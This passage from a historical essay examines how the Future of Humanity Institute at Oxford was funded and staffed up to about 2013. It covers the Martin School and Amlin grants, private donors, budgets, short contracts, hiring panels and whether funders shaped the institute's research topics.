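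Kaj_Sotala answered the complaint by quoting Bostrom's explanation from June, which does not fit this case very well because there is no sign that a funder had asked for a paper on Locke. Shulman had offered a likelier reason in the earlier thread, that academics are hard to move off their existing research agendas. Mandelbaum stayed from June 2010 to July 2011 and left for a regular philosophy job, which papers on the philosophy of mind would have helped him get far more than papers on human extinction. If he chose his topics for that reason, the career rules of philosophy pulled his work away from the institute's main questions, and more unrestricted money would have helped only if it had paid for a longer contract or a different person.

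### Replies to the argument

Some of the work said to be off course was on subjects the founders had chosen. Human enhancement was part of the plan from the start, and Rice notes that Bostrom listed it among the institute's three streams of work in a speech at its welcome event. But by 2010, Sandberg writes, the likely impact of enhancement looked minor beside global catastrophic risks and AI. So Bostrom could have started a project in 2006 because he thought it important and called it less relevant in 2011, without any funder having diverted him. Even in 2015 he told Open Philanthropy that human enhancement would probably reduce existential risk, so he is unlikely to have thought all of that work irrelevant.

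The legible papers also did the institute some good. Between November 2005 and July 2007 it reported 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books. About two journal papers a month is a lot for such a small group, even if the count included associates' work. By 2011 its most-cited article was Bostrom and Sandberg's on cognitive enhancement. Some readers had heard of the institute through that article before it turned to AI, but a reputation in bioethics would not necessarily persuade anyone to take human extinction seriously.

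Whether the grants did harm also depends on what would have happened without them. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Against Increasing the Power of Grant Agencies in Philosophy*, opposed pushing the whole discipline further into "the grant-getting game", though he did not object to philosophers taking money for work they already wanted to do. A philosopher who lived entirely on grants disagreed in the comments. Without that funding, this person might well have found a teaching job, but the number of teaching jobs is fixed, so there would have been one philosopher fewer. The same may be true of the institute. If a grant paid for a researcher who would otherwise not have been there, it did harm to the study of extinction only to the extent that it used time that people like Bostrom and Sandberg would have spent on something they thought more important. Nobody seems to have recorded how much of their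 time the grants used.

The testimony for this case also has limits. Bostrom and Armstrong were both addressing potential donors, and any director would tell donors that more money would improve the work. Sandberg wrote after the faculty had closed the institute, when he had good reason to resent academic rules. He and Bostrom are also not fully independent sources, because Sandberg cites Bostrom's comment for the concern about focus. Sandberg words his claims cautiously, writing that research "might" have to be on less relevant topics and that "some" hires were constrained.

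Still, I would not dismiss them, if only because the donors had noticed the scattered output for themselves.

 The scatter is well attested. What caused it is much less certain.

Sandberg's history also gives some reason to doubt the case against short funding and the faculty. He lists short renewable contracts among the things that made the institute work, because the university made it almost impossible to fire anyone. He admits that the institute did not put enough effort into university politics. Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Ough quotes, wrote more harshly that in his time the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

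### Where the two views part

Few people dispute that Oxford gave the institute freedom or that some of its work was irrelevant to its purpose. They disagree on four questions.

The Martin School's first grant was limited to three years. The school extended it, but a researcher whose contract was running out could not have known that it would. In 2008–09 about half of the Institute's budget came from private donors, and one person gave most of that half.

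Sandberg says that outside members of appointment panels limited some hiring choices. But one LessWrong commenter thought in 2012 that the institute had until recently lacked suitable people more than money. If hardly anyone could do the work, the panels had fewer good candidates to reject.

Whether funders chose the institute's topics depends on what it would have studied anyway, which may differ from grant to grant. Ough writes that money from the reinsurer Amlin obliged the institute to study insurance "in the early days", but that partnership was announced only in May 2013, so it cannot explain the institute's choice of topics before then. Sandberg calls the insurance work useful but "not a natural fit", although Ough heard that he found it fascinating.

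The Singularity Institute is the obvious comparison for judging whether an independent body would have done better. One of its employees, who posted as lukeprog, compared the two in the September discussion. He was glad to work for the more flexible organisation, but he knew of no other philosophy institute that had published as much original and important work as FHI in such a short time.

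## How much money there was, who gave it and how long it lasted

The fullest public account of the institute's income is a footnote in Sandberg's history. The sums it lists for 2005 to 2016 total a little over £4 million. A single donation in 2018 was worth up to £13.3 million, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018).

The figures in the table are Sandberg's, except in the last row, which covers a European project that he describes without giving a sum. FutureTech was the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, a second research programme that Bostrom directed from the same offices.

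| Source | Sum | Years | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | £1.3 million | 2006–2012 | Core support for the institute, for three years at first |
| Martin School, for FutureTech | £1.2 million | 2012–2014 | Research on long-range technological change and its social effects |
| A private donor, for FutureTech | £225,000 | 2012–2014 | A supplement to the School's grant |
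| Amlin | £0.9 million | 2013–2016 | Joint research on systemic risk in insurance |
| Private individuals | £760,000 | Before 2016 | Mixed: some gifts were free of conditions, and at least one paid for a particular researcher |
| European Union, for ENHANCE | Not known | 2006–2008 | Research on human enhancement, with deliverables |

Sandberg also says that 60 per cent of the money came from the Martin School, 20 per cent from Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors. The School's two rounds came to £2.5 million, Amlin's funding to £0.9 million and the private donations to £0.76 million, for a total of £4.16 million. The shares are therefore 60, 22 and 18 per cent, which fits Sandberg's split. It is unclear whether the private donations already include the £225,000 for FutureTech. If they do not, the shares are 57, 21 and 22 per cent, which to the nearest ten are also 60, 20 and 20.

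The split leaves out the European money, which matters because ENHANCE ran when the institute was at its smallest and even a modest grant would have been a large part of its income. Sandberg also leaves out the awards that followed *Superintelligence*, although two big ones date from 2015. The percentages therefore describe the institute before the book made it famous.

### Four salaries

The School's first £1.3 million, spread over seven calendar years, comes to about £186,000 a year. The institute published a budget in its first achievements report, in July 2007. Four years later, LessWrong readers examined it in the comments on Kaj_Sotala's comparison of the institute with the Singularity Institute. By their reading, a research fellow cost about £45,000 a year and Bostrom about £50,000, so a director and three fellows would have cost about £185,000. The School's average payment would have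 covered these four researchers but left almost nothing for an administrator, a conference or the rent.

Costs had risen by April 2014, when Ó hÉigeartaigh went through the institute's finances with a colleague. *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014) gives the cost of employing a researcher for a year as around £55,000, including pension, national insurance, office rent and an £8,000 infrastructure charge to the university. Travel, workshops and a share of the administration brought the total to about £77,000. At those rates, £186,000 would have paid for two or three people.

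The budget was £203,665 for the year from November 2005 and £263,113 for the following year. If the School paid for all of this, the first two budgets used more than a third of its £1.3 million, leaving only about £167,000 a year for the other five years. But those budgets may include European money.

One of the LessWrong readers noticed that the institute seemed to have spent only £135,815 of its £263,113 budget in 2006–07, and wondered who got the surplus. There was probably little surplus. *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* dates the report to 18 July 2007, and the budget year ran until November, so the figure could cover at most eight and a half months. Two of the research fellows had also started only in December. At the same rate, spending for the whole year would have been about £190,000, still below the budget but very close to what the School paid on average.

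### The extensions, and one large donor

The first three years of funding ran out around the end of 2008. Sandberg mentions "subsequent extensions", so the School must have renewed the grant at least twice before its direct support stopped in 2012. The extensions could have been for three years and then one, but no public account gives their dates or lengths, or how much notice Bostrom had. Knowing the notice would tell us most about what it was like to work there in the autumn of 2008.

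The School had certainly renewed by the following year. In its annual report for October 2008 to September 2009, which one of Kaj_Sotala's commenters quoted, the institute said that about half its budget came from the School and about half from "a few visionary philanthropists". It listed five entries for the year's donations:

- an unnamed philanthropist, £161,308
- a second, £9,392
- a third, £13,435
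- the Bright Horizons Foundation, £46,072
- everyone else, £780

That adds up to £230,987, and the first donor gave 70 per cent of it. This donor's gift in one year equalled more than a fifth of everything Sandberg credits to private individuals before 2016. The next report, covering 2008 to 2010, recorded only about ten private donations. So in these years the institute depended on the School and a donor whose name it did not publish. Another commenter said that some of the unpaid research associates gave money to the institute.

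The commenter who quoted the report doubled the donations to get a total income of roughly £462,000, which Kaj_Sotala gave in his post as $711,000. This total is uncertain because "about half" is imprecise and a gift that arrives in one year may be meant for several. If the School paid only its long-run average, the total was nearer £417,000.

Readers could not work out how such a small group had spent £460,000 either. Salaries seemed to account for about £180,000. Others in the thread suggested rent, conferences, travel, pension contributions and the share taken by the university and the faculty. But even at the full 2014 rate of £77,000 a head, four researchers would cost £308,000. The most likely explanation is that the institute saved some of the big gift that year, which would have been sensible, since it could not count on a second one.

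The Singularity Institute, a small independent charity in California, had roughly as much money as the Future of Humanity Institute. It took in $426,000 in 2008 and $628,000 in 2009 and, like the Oxford institute, paid three people.

Donating to the institute was also harder than it should have been. An American reader in the same thread had considered it, but the direct route seemed to be open only to people in Britain. From the United States he would have had to give to a separate organisation and write in the institute's name, and he was not confident that the money would reach the institute. He left his existing donations unchanged.

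### Martin's offer of 2009

Martin's second pledge of $50 million, made in March 2009 during a banking crisis, depended on other donors matching it within a year. He later admitted that "people thought I was nuts". But 30 donors contributed, including philanthropists, charities, companies and research bodies, and the Oxford Martin School announced $100 million for 19 projects, having received more than 35 applications.

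FutureTech was not one of the 19, although it began the year after the School announced the results. The James Martin 21st Century School's *Special edition summer newsletter 2010* (2010) marks 15 institutes and programmes as new and describes newly funded projects at four existing ones, for a total of 19. They include vaccine design, tidal power, computational cosmology and the future of cities. The newsletter lists the Future of Humanity Institute only as an existing member, with no new project, and does not mention FutureTech. *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* treats the challenge as a boost to "institutes like FHI", but the list does not support that, unless the new money indirectly left the School with more to spend on its older members.

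The institute may have missed out because the gifts were so large. The average project got $5.3 million, or about £3.4 million at the time, which is more than the School gave the institute and FutureTech together in ten years. The average donor gave about $1.7 million, while the institute's biggest known supporter had given about $250,000. To use Martin's scheme, Bostrom would have needed a donor who was much richer or much more convinced. It is not known whether he applied.

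Subjects that already had wealthy backers gained most from Martin's matching scheme, so it was of least use to the kind of work his first gift had made possible. It is hard to blame him for this, since any matching offer depends on what other donors want to fund.

### Why the School gives two end dates

The Oxford Martin School has published two different dates for the end of its support. *The Future of Humanity Institute*, a page in the School's list of past programmes, gives 2012 as the end of direct funding, while the announcement of the 2018 donation states that the School funded the institute until 2015.

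Both dates are correct, because there were two grants. The money that began with Martin's gift in 2005 stopped in 2012, which agrees with Sandberg's footnote. FutureTech had its own grant, which ran from 2011 to 2015, according to the Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology*. The School has sometimes described FutureTech as a separate programme and sometimes as part of the institute. Its 2015 notice, *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence*, describes FutureTech as the institute's own programme, and the 2018 announcement evidently treats it the same way.

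When Beckstead wrote up his conversation in 2014, he reasonably referred to both FHI and FutureTech as FHI. By then one grant paid for Bostrom's salary and most of the researchers' shared expenses, including visitors, conferences, workshops and the website. It was due to end in August 2015, which fits only FutureTech's grant.

If FutureTech's £1.2 million lasted from the programme's launch in September 2011 until August 2015, it provided £300,000 a year. At 2014 prices, that would pay for four or five researchers, or fewer once Bostrom is included, because a professor costs much more to employ. Sandberg dates the money to 2012 to 2014, which would make it £400,000 a year, enough for five to seven researchers. Either sum is a large increase on the first grant, and £400,000 is more than twice what that grant provided per year.

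The £225,000 supplement may have paid for just one person, Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI safety. He joined in 2012, and a donor named Alexander Tamas paid for his fellowship until the summer of 2015. Three years of a researcher at £77,000 a year comes to £231,000, which is close to the supplement. Sandberg does not name FutureTech's private donor, but Tamas is a plausible candidate.

### Two contracts and seven weeks of reserves

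Amlin's £0.9 million came next, from a partnership that Sandberg believes was the philosophy faculty's first with industry. The partnership ran until April 2016, so it was worth about £300,000 a year.

By April 2014 the institute's budget was about £700,000, more than three times that of its first year. This paid for nine researchers, two project managers and an administrator. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that over 80 per cent came from industry and academic funders through two large projects. The sums above fit this well: £300,000 from FutureTech and £300,000 from Amlin make 86 per cent of £700,000. (At £400,000 a year for FutureTech, the two would have used up the whole budget and left no room for Tamas's donation, which is another reason to prefer the lower figure.)

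In 2008–09 the institute had relied on the School and a single rich donor. Five years later it still relied on the School, but an insurance company had replaced the donor. It had about £100,000 in reserves and general funds, enough to run for seven weeks. It had no guaranteed grant income after April 2016, although Ó hÉigeartaigh expected to win some before then. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, had just agreed to pay for Toby Ord, part of the philosopher Hilary Greaves's time and one new researcher to work on population ethics. A smaller application for part of Sandberg's salary had reached the final round at a public research council.

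Little of this information was public at the time. The institute wrote progress reports for its institutional funders, but the funders had asked it not to keep them online, and it seems to have published no annual report between 2010 and 2015. The figures for 2008–09 are therefore more detailed than those for the much bigger budgets that followed.

### What staff said they would do with more

The institute asked the public for help several times in these years. In November 2012 Maxwell, a LessWrong member, summarised his correspondence with Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stuart Armstrong in *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2012). The institute then had seven full-time researchers, more than ever before. It wanted to expand its work on machine intelligence, surveillance and the risks of synthetic biology, and had turned away talented people for lack of money. It also wanted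 to do more work for the general public, which ordinary academic funders were unlikely to pay for.

A year into FutureTech, the institute had more money than ever before, but the new money had gone into other posts. Armstrong and Sandberg, two of its best-known researchers, were the two paid from its unassigned funds, and they did not know who would pay them the next year. Armstrong thought the prospects for academic funding were "a bit iffy, with some possible hopes". Ó hÉigeartaigh was more cheerful, though he was working overtime to cover for a missing administrator.

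Armstrong explained in a follow-up comment that a regular donation with a fixed end date was as good as a lump sum, while one without any commitment was worth less because it added to the uncertainty. Some of the money would pay for more staff and longer contracts.

A year later, a commenter on Hallquist's *Donating to MIRI vs FHI vs CEA vs CFAR* (2013), a discussion of where to send Christmas donations, cited the Amlin contract as a reason to give to the institute. He had chosen it that year because it seemed more underfunded than the former Singularity Institute, which he said reached the limit on every fundraiser it held. The Oxford institute, he wrote, was "having to do a collaboration with an insurance company to stay afloat". That is a slight overstatement, since without Amlin it would still have had about £400,000 a year, roughly what it had operated on in 2009, though it would probably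 have had to let several people go.

The April 2014 conversation has the most detail. Beckstead worked at the institute and warned readers that he might have asked easy questions, though he thought most were plainly factual. He asked Ó hÉigeartaigh what the institute would do with each of three sums of money.

With about £60,000, the institute might run thesis prizes, add to its reserves, or fly in journalists. It had flown in Ross Andersen once before and was pleased with the resulting coverage. With about £600,000, it would hire a project manager and assistants, secure Bostrom's salary after August 2015, extend contracts that were running out, and move some researchers off restrictive grants. With £3 million, it would set up a joint programme with the new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, for which a joint application had recently failed, and study particular risks,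 such as nuclear war, very thoroughly.

A donated pound also paid for more research than a pound from a research council. The councils required the university to charge the full economic cost of each post, which made a researcher considerably more expensive, but the institute could usually get full-cost charging waived when a philanthropist was paying.

Ó hÉigeartaigh had evidence that the institute was limited by money. About a year and a half earlier, four excellent candidates had applied for one post, and the institute would have hired all four with enough money. It hired one straight away and another a year later, and a third went to a different project. Beckstead, who had joined in June 2013, believed that he had earlier been among the people it could not afford. Ó hÉigeartaigh also said that finding good people would become more of a problem if £2 million suddenly arrived, but he thought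 a more systematic search would easily solve it.

In September 2014 the institute made a general appeal for money in *The Future of Humanity Institute could make use of your money* (Dewey, 2014). *Superintelligence* had just come out, and the grant that paid its author had eleven months left.

### How precarious it was

The funding looks steadier in hindsight than it felt at the time. The School never promised more than a few years of support at once, but it supported Bostrom's group continuously for ten years. The big sources also overlapped. FutureTech began before the first grant ended, and the Amlin contract began two years before FutureTech was due to end. Each known budget was larger than the one before. None of these accounts mentions a researcher having to leave because a grant ran out, although an institute looking for donors might leave that out.

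Nobody in 2008 could have predicted that a stranger would give £161,308, and in April 2014 Bostrom's salary was still not secured beyond the summer of 2015. *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* dates the announcement of $1.5 million for Bostrom from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with AI risk, to 1 July 2015, and that of a European Research Council grant of €2 million to 1 September. Although Bostrom had written a bestseller by then, the first announcement came only weeks before the old grant ran out in August.

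The institute was small for most of this period, and it would have been small even with longer grants, because £186,000 a year pays for four salaries. But short grants also left people without funding between one grant and the next. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that this happened quite often, and that the institute had recently drained its reserves to keep two researchers on while they waited for new funding.

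This was also its cheapest problem to solve. He wanted about £50,000 more in reserve to cover such gaps, less than it cost to employ one researcher for a year.

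## Who was hired, who was associated, and whom the rules kept out

Sandberg counts three salaried researchers in the early years, apart from Bostrom, but there are four candidates: Sandberg himself, Rebecca Roache, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Nicholas Shackel. The most likely explanation is that someone else was paying Sandberg at first. *Anders Sandberg*, a profile by Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, lists him in 2006 and 2007 as a researcher at the Uehiro Centre, working on the European ENHANCE project, and as a fellow of the institute only from 2007. An early biography from the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, likewise describes him as a postdoctoral assistant at the Centre and a "research associate" of the institute.

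So Sandberg, the institute's best-known early recruit, was probably on its neighbour's payroll for his first year or so. Roache joined in 2006, and Hillerbrand and Shackel followed in December, making three fellows. Sandberg's move would have made four, but Shackel left for Cardiff University. An undated contributor list on Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog that began in November 2007, places Shackel at Cardiff and Roache and Sandberg still at the institute. It is fair to say that the institute usually had three fellows, though it may have had four for part of 2007, because Shackel organised a conference for it that June on how probability theory bears on disagreement.

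### Sandberg before the assessors

Sandberg's appointment is the only one from these years that anyone has described in detail. He arrived for his interview on a wet day in July 2005, and told Ough that he could not tell which century he was in as he walked along Queen's Lane. The interview room seemed to him to have decades of philosophers' pipe smoke in its walls. Bostrom already knew him from the Extropians, but faculty staff assessed him.

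Sandberg's background was unusual for a candidate in a philosophy department. His doctorate was in computer science, on neural-network models of memory. He had chaired the Swedish Transhumanist Association and co-founded a think tank called Eudoxa, and he had most recently worked on a travelling exhibition about the brain, for everyone "from kindergarten kids to professors". According to a biography that the Future of Humanity Institute published for its 2008 conference, he was responsible for ENHANCE's public outreach and online presence. If that was the job on offer in July 2005, it made sense to bring up web design and the exhibition, though Ough's account of the interview treats Sandberg's mention of web design with some amusement.

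The project on cognitive enhancement needed a scientist with a doctorate who could explain the brain to the public, and Sandberg was one. The assessors could therefore appoint him without deciding whether transhumanism or human extinction was a respectable subject. They might have hesitated longer over a post for thinking about the future of humanity in general. Sandberg started work in January 2006, six months after the interview.

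### What Bostrom was looking for

Bostrom told Ough that he wanted "brainpower especially", and people who were willing and able to work where no clear method existed yet. He was looking for general skill at thinking, which he said often came with some kind of polymathy. That skill is hard to describe in a job advertisement, and harder to demonstrate to a panel used to judging candidates by their publications.

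Hillerbrand fits the description best. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's page on its former staff, she had a doctorate in philosophy, for a prize-winning thesis on the ethics of technology. When she joined, she was finishing a second doctorate, on turbulence, in theoretical physics. Her job was to work on decisions under risk and uncertainty. She could follow both the physics of a disaster and the philosophical argument about what its probability meant.

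Roache had a philosophy doctorate from Cambridge but had then worked in IT for three and a half years and taught briefly in London. At the institute she worked mainly on the ethics of enhancement and wrote several papers on it with Bostrom. Shackel had the most conventional record of the three. He had lectured at Aberdeen, worked on rationality and its paradoxes, and published in *Mind* and other established journals. His post was in theoretical ethics.

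### The roster to 2013

Most of the dates in the table come from *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, which relies on LinkedIn profiles, curricula vitae and archived staff pages. Guy Kahane's dates come from his curriculum vitae, Kahane (2017). "By" a date means that the person was certainly there then but may have arrived earlier.

| Person | Training or field | Post | Dates | Paymaster |
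|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anders Sandberg | Computational neuroscience | ENHANCE researcher, then research fellow from 2007 | January 2006 to 2024 | European Union, then several others |
| Rebecca Roache | Philosophy | Research fellow | From 2006 | Probably the Martin School |
| Rafaela Hillerbrand | Philosophy and physics | Research fellow | December 2006 to October 2008 | Not known |
| Nicholas Shackel | Philosophy | Research fellow | From December 2006 | Not known |
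| Guy Kahane | Philosophy and psychology | Research associate | 2006 to 2012 | Main post at the Uehiro Centre |
| Toby Ord | Computer science and philosophy | Research associate, then research fellow | On staff by November 2012 | Balliol College, then FutureTech |
| Eric Mandelbaum | Philosophy of mind | Postdoctoral research fellow | June 2010 to July 2011 | Not known |
| Stuart Armstrong | "Hard science" | Research fellow | From September 2011 | Unassigned funds in 2012 |
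| Daniel Dewey | AI safety | Research fellow | From 2012 | Alexander Tamas |
| Vincent Müller | Philosophy of AI | Research fellow | By June 2013 | Probably FutureTech |
| Carl Frey | Automation and employment | Research fellow | By June 2013 | Probably FutureTech |
| Nick Beckstead | Long-term priorities | Research fellow | June 2013 to November 2014 | Not known |
| Eric Drexler | Engineering and nanotechnology | Outside contact, later senior researcher | Probably after 2012 | Not known |
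| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Administration | Academic project manager | By November 2012 | Not known |

Job titles don't reliably show who paid a researcher's salary. The University of Kent's *Rebecca Roache* calls her a former James Martin Research Fellow, and the School probably did pay her salary. IEET, a technology-ethics organisation, gives Armstrong the same title in an introduction that mentions his 2014 book, but in November 2012 his salary was coming out of the institute's unassigned funds.

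Sandberg's funding was even more complicated. He moved from the European project to the School's grant, was on unassigned funds by late 2012, and became a senior researcher on the Amlin insurance project in 2013. CSaP's undated profile, *Dr Anders Sandberg*, also lists a fellowship from AXA, another insurer. None of these sources alone could have supported him for the eighteen years he stayed.

Ord's start date is the hardest to establish. Ough calls him one of Bostrom's first selections, and the two published together in 2006, but Ord was a graduate student then. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy dates his Oxford degrees from 2003 to 2009. He then held a junior research fellowship at Balliol College. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Toby Ord* describes the fellowship as his main academic post, held alongside positions at the institute and the Uehiro Centre. A LessWrong page about the institute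 accordingly lists him as a research associate.

Toby Ord's earliest salaried post under Bostrom for which there is good evidence is a fellowship with FutureTech, listed in DCP3's *Toby Ord*, a contributor's biography from a global health project. The fellowship cannot have begun before September 2011, when the programme was launched. Armstrong told LessWrong readers in November 2012 that the institute had "giving what we can" on staff, and he must have meant Ord, who founded the charity of that name. Bostrom selected Ord early as a co-author, but seems to have employed him only about five years later.

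Drexler was not an early hire either, although Ough's book calls him one; the magazine version describes him only as a senior researcher. In the same exchange of November 2012, recorded in *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Armstrong said that the institute dealt mostly with outside individuals rather than organisations, and gave Robin Hanson, Drexler and Milan Ćirković as examples. Drexler had spoken at a seminar there that May with the physicist David Deutsch. A photograph of the seminar also shows Owain Evans, who did not join until 2015, so not everyone in the room was on the staff.

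Müller was there that day too, and his presence may be more significant, since Sandberg writes that Müller joined because of FutureTech. The timeline gives 2013 for both Müller and Frey based on a staff page archived that June, so either man could have arrived the year before.

Ó hÉigeartaigh reported seven full-time researchers in November 2012, but nobody published the list. They may have been Bostrom, Sandberg, Armstrong, Ord, Dewey, Müller and Frey, if he counted the institute's director and FutureTech's staff. If this reconstruction is right, five of the seven had posts connected with FutureTech, counting Bostrom as its director. Dewey certainly did, because the Oxford Martin School's *Ensuring artificial intelligence benefits humanity* (2015) places his fellowship in that programme. Most of the growth from the original three fellows came with the School's second grant.

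The years between are less clear. Hillerbrand and Shackel had both left by the end of 2008. Roache moved to the Oxford Centre for Neuroethics, probably no earlier than 2009, when Kahane's post there began. If she had left by the time Mandelbaum arrived in June 2010, Mandelbaum and Sandberg were the only research fellows on the roster for the following year.

### Two or three years at a time

Research fellows usually got two- or three-year contracts. Bostrom could hardly have offered longer ones at first, because the School had promised him only three years of funding. But Sandberg defends short contracts as a good policy in their own right, because Oxford made it so hard to dismiss anyone that the institute could take a chance on an unusual candidate only if the appointment would end automatically. He estimates that "maybe about 30%" of the people hired were offered an extension.

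That is close to Shulman's 2011 guess that it took two or three hires to find one really useful researcher. A rough calculation shows why the policy was attractive. A two-year contract cost £154,000 at the 2014 rate of £77,000 a year. If three in ten researchers were worth keeping, the institute spent about £510,000 to find each one, and presumably got some good papers from the other seven. A single bad permanent appointment would have cost more than that within seven years.

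But the 30 per cent figure covers the institute's whole life and is probably too low for the early years. In 2018 the institute started a programme that took on young researchers for two years at a time, and from 2020 the faculty stopped it from hiring. Both would lower the figure if Sandberg included them.

The early fellows whose dates are known also left before the question of an extension would have come up. Hillerbrand left after 22 months for a junior professorship at Aachen, Mandelbaum left after 13 months for Yale, and Beckstead left after 17 months. The date of Shackel's departure is unknown, but he also left for a better job, a senior lectureship. There is no known case before 2013 of Bostrom declining to renew a fellow's contract because he regretted the hire. His more common problem was that people he had trained went elsewhere, and short contracts give people a reason to start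 looking early.

Sandberg also credits short contracts with attracting people who loved the work and putting off careerists. This is plausible, but they must also have put off people who loved the work but had children or a mortgage. Sandberg himself began as a lodger in Derek Parfit's house, in what he calls a "silly little room", and a two-year contract is easier for a lodger to accept than for most people.

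Not all the staff shared his enthusiasm at the time. When Armstrong listed uses for extra money in 2012, he put longer contracts for existing staff right after new hires.

Sandberg also argues that an institute needs long-term funding, which is compatible with his praise of short contracts. A director with ten years of funding can offer someone a two-year contract and keep them on if it works out. The early institute had short contracts but lacked long-term funding, so Bostrom could not promise to keep even the people he was sure about.

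### What the associates added

Associates cost very little and covered subjects that three fellows could not. Kahane worked along the corridor as deputy director of the Uehiro Centre. Jason Matheny, who worked on technology forecasting and risk assessment, was a doctoral student in applied economics at Johns Hopkins University. He had previously worked at the World Bank and a biosecurity centre.

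Ćirković was an astrophysicist who had been writing papers with Bostrom since 2000. He co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and in 2010 he, Sandberg and Bostrom published a paper on what they called the "anthropic shadow". Nobody can look back on a disaster that left no observers, so the historical record that survivors see will contain too few of the worst disasters, and estimates of the danger based directly on that record will be too low. Philosophers alone would have had trouble writing this paper, and Ćirković did not need a salary from the institute to help write it.

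A disadvantage of the arrangement was that associates had their own careers, and the institute took credit for work that had little to do with its purpose. Its list of books, for example, included a collection of essays on Wittgenstein that Kahane had co-edited. Some of the scattered output that worried donors in 2011 was work of this kind, which had cost the institute very little money.

Robin Hanson, an economist interested in prediction markets and cognitive biases, had the widest influence of any associate. On 20 November 2006 he started a group blog, Overcoming Bias, with the institute's support. An early version of the site lists twenty-one contributors. Four worked with Bostrom's group in Oxford (Bostrom, Sandberg, Roache and Shackel), and Hanson and Kahane were associates. The other fifteen included Yudkowsky and Shulman. Contributors did not have to pass an appointment panel, so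 Yudkowsky, who had no academic post, could publish on the same terms as an Oxford professor.

The blog also suited ideas that were not ready for a journal. On New Year's Day 2009 Bostrom used it to propose that someone unsure which moral theory is true should treat the theories like parties in a parliament, each with an influence on the decision. He mentioned a paper in progress with Ord, but it had apparently not appeared nine years later.

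LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias and opened in February 2009. The institute sponsored it but wrote little for it, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. Bostrom and his colleagues, partly through the work of one unpaid associate, had thus helped create the site whose readers questioned the institute's focus in 2011. Bostrom was hoping for money from those same readers.

Peter Taylor connected the institute with the insurance business. He had a doctorate in the foundations of quantum theory and had spent 25 years in the Lloyd's insurance market, where he managed IT and loss-modelling departments. Between 2005 and 2007 he helped to establish the Lighthill Risk Network, which put insurers in touch with scientists who understood the insured hazards. Sandberg writes that Taylor started it together with the institute's programme on catastrophic risk. Taylor had been a colleague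 at the institute for years by the time of its 2013 partnership with Amlin, though nobody credits him with the partnership.

### Did the panels narrow the choice?

Sandberg complains that, in the early years, some hires had to produce work that other academics, including the outside faculty members on the appointment panels, could understand. He says that throughout the institute's life it was "nearly impossible" to appoint senior researchers whose discipline belonged to another faculty. He adds that the rules shut out people who lacked a conventional academic background, meaning those who were not postdoctoral researchers from elite universities, and in some instances practically prevented the institute from hiring people from under-represented groups. He does not name a candidate or a year for any of these claims.

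The early appointments give the complaint some support. Roache, Hillerbrand, Shackel and Mandelbaum all had records that a philosophy panel would recognise. Mandelbaum is the most suggestive case, because donors struggled to see what his work had to do with existential risk, while philosophers would readily have seen its merit. But there is no evidence that the panel preferred him and Bostrom did not. Bostrom may have taken the kind of risk he described to donors in 2011, by hiring a strong researcher who might end up working on something else.

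Other appointments count against the complaint. Sandberg had no philosophy degree, Armstrong came from science, and Frey worked on employment. Roache had worked in IT for longer than many people spend as postdocs. The faculty evidently did not insist on philosophers or on an unbroken academic career. But Sandberg was hired for the European project, and Dewey and probably Frey were hired with money for FutureTech. Panels may have accepted unusual candidates more readily when a funder had already specified what the job was for. Armstrong doesn't fit this explanation well, since he was on unassigned funds a year after he arrived, and there are too few appointments to settle the question.

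The rule about senior people could rarely have affected hiring before 2013, because the institute could seldom afford them. Hanson and Ćirković were established in other disciplines and were associates rather than employees. This could be because the rule kept them out or because they already had jobs they liked. No account describes Bostrom trying to hire either of them, or Yudkowsky, who would have failed almost any test of credentials but had his own organisation in California.

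There is clearer evidence that lack of money kept people out. In November 2012 Armstrong named Beckstead as someone the institute would like to hire, and it hired him the following June. The only people known to have missed out in these years, even temporarily, are Beckstead and the other strong candidates the institute could not afford.

That does not fully clear the panels of blame. A surplus of good conventional applicants would not have helped Bostrom much if he wanted an unconventional one, and staff pages do not list people who read the advertisement but did not apply because they thought Oxford would never take them.

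The most damaging evidence about the faculty is from much later. Bostrom's complaint to Ough that it would replace a teacher of ancient philosophy after forty years with another one belongs to an account of the quarrel that closed the institute, as does the hiring freeze of 2020. Sandberg blames that freeze and the faculty's limited capacity to process appointments for the large part of the record 2018 grant that went unspent. By then the institute had about forty staff, and the faculty may have coped well enough when there were only three or four.

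Even with plenty of money, Bostrom's group had trouble finding the people it wanted. Sandberg writes that applicants often seemed too attached to narrow topics and not interested enough in connecting their research with anyone else's. In 2018 the institute responded by training its own researchers in the two-year programme for young researchers.

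## Whether funding decided what was studied

If funders chose the institute's subjects, as Bostrom's 2011 complaint implies, topics should have appeared when someone offered to pay for them and faded when the money ran out. The table lists the main topics up to 2013 and their funders. Entries naming the Martin School or private donors are partly guesses, because these funders mostly supported the institute as a whole and nobody published a breakdown by topic.

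| Topic | Main years up to 2013 | Funder | In the 2005 programme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophic and existential risk | From 2005 | Martin School and private donors | Yes, one programme of four |
| Human enhancement, mainly cognitive | 2005 to about 2010 | European Union from 2006 to 2008, and the Martin School | Yes, two programmes of four |
| How to reason about very uncertain futures | From 2006 | Martin School and private donors | Partly, as a tool for studying risk |
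| Brain emulation | 2007 to 2008 | No known sponsor | Not by name |
| Risks from AI | From about 2009 | Martin School, then also FutureTech and private donors | AI appears once, as an example |
| Automation of jobs | 2013 | FutureTech | No |
| Systemic risk in insurance | From 2013 | Amlin | No |

### The European project

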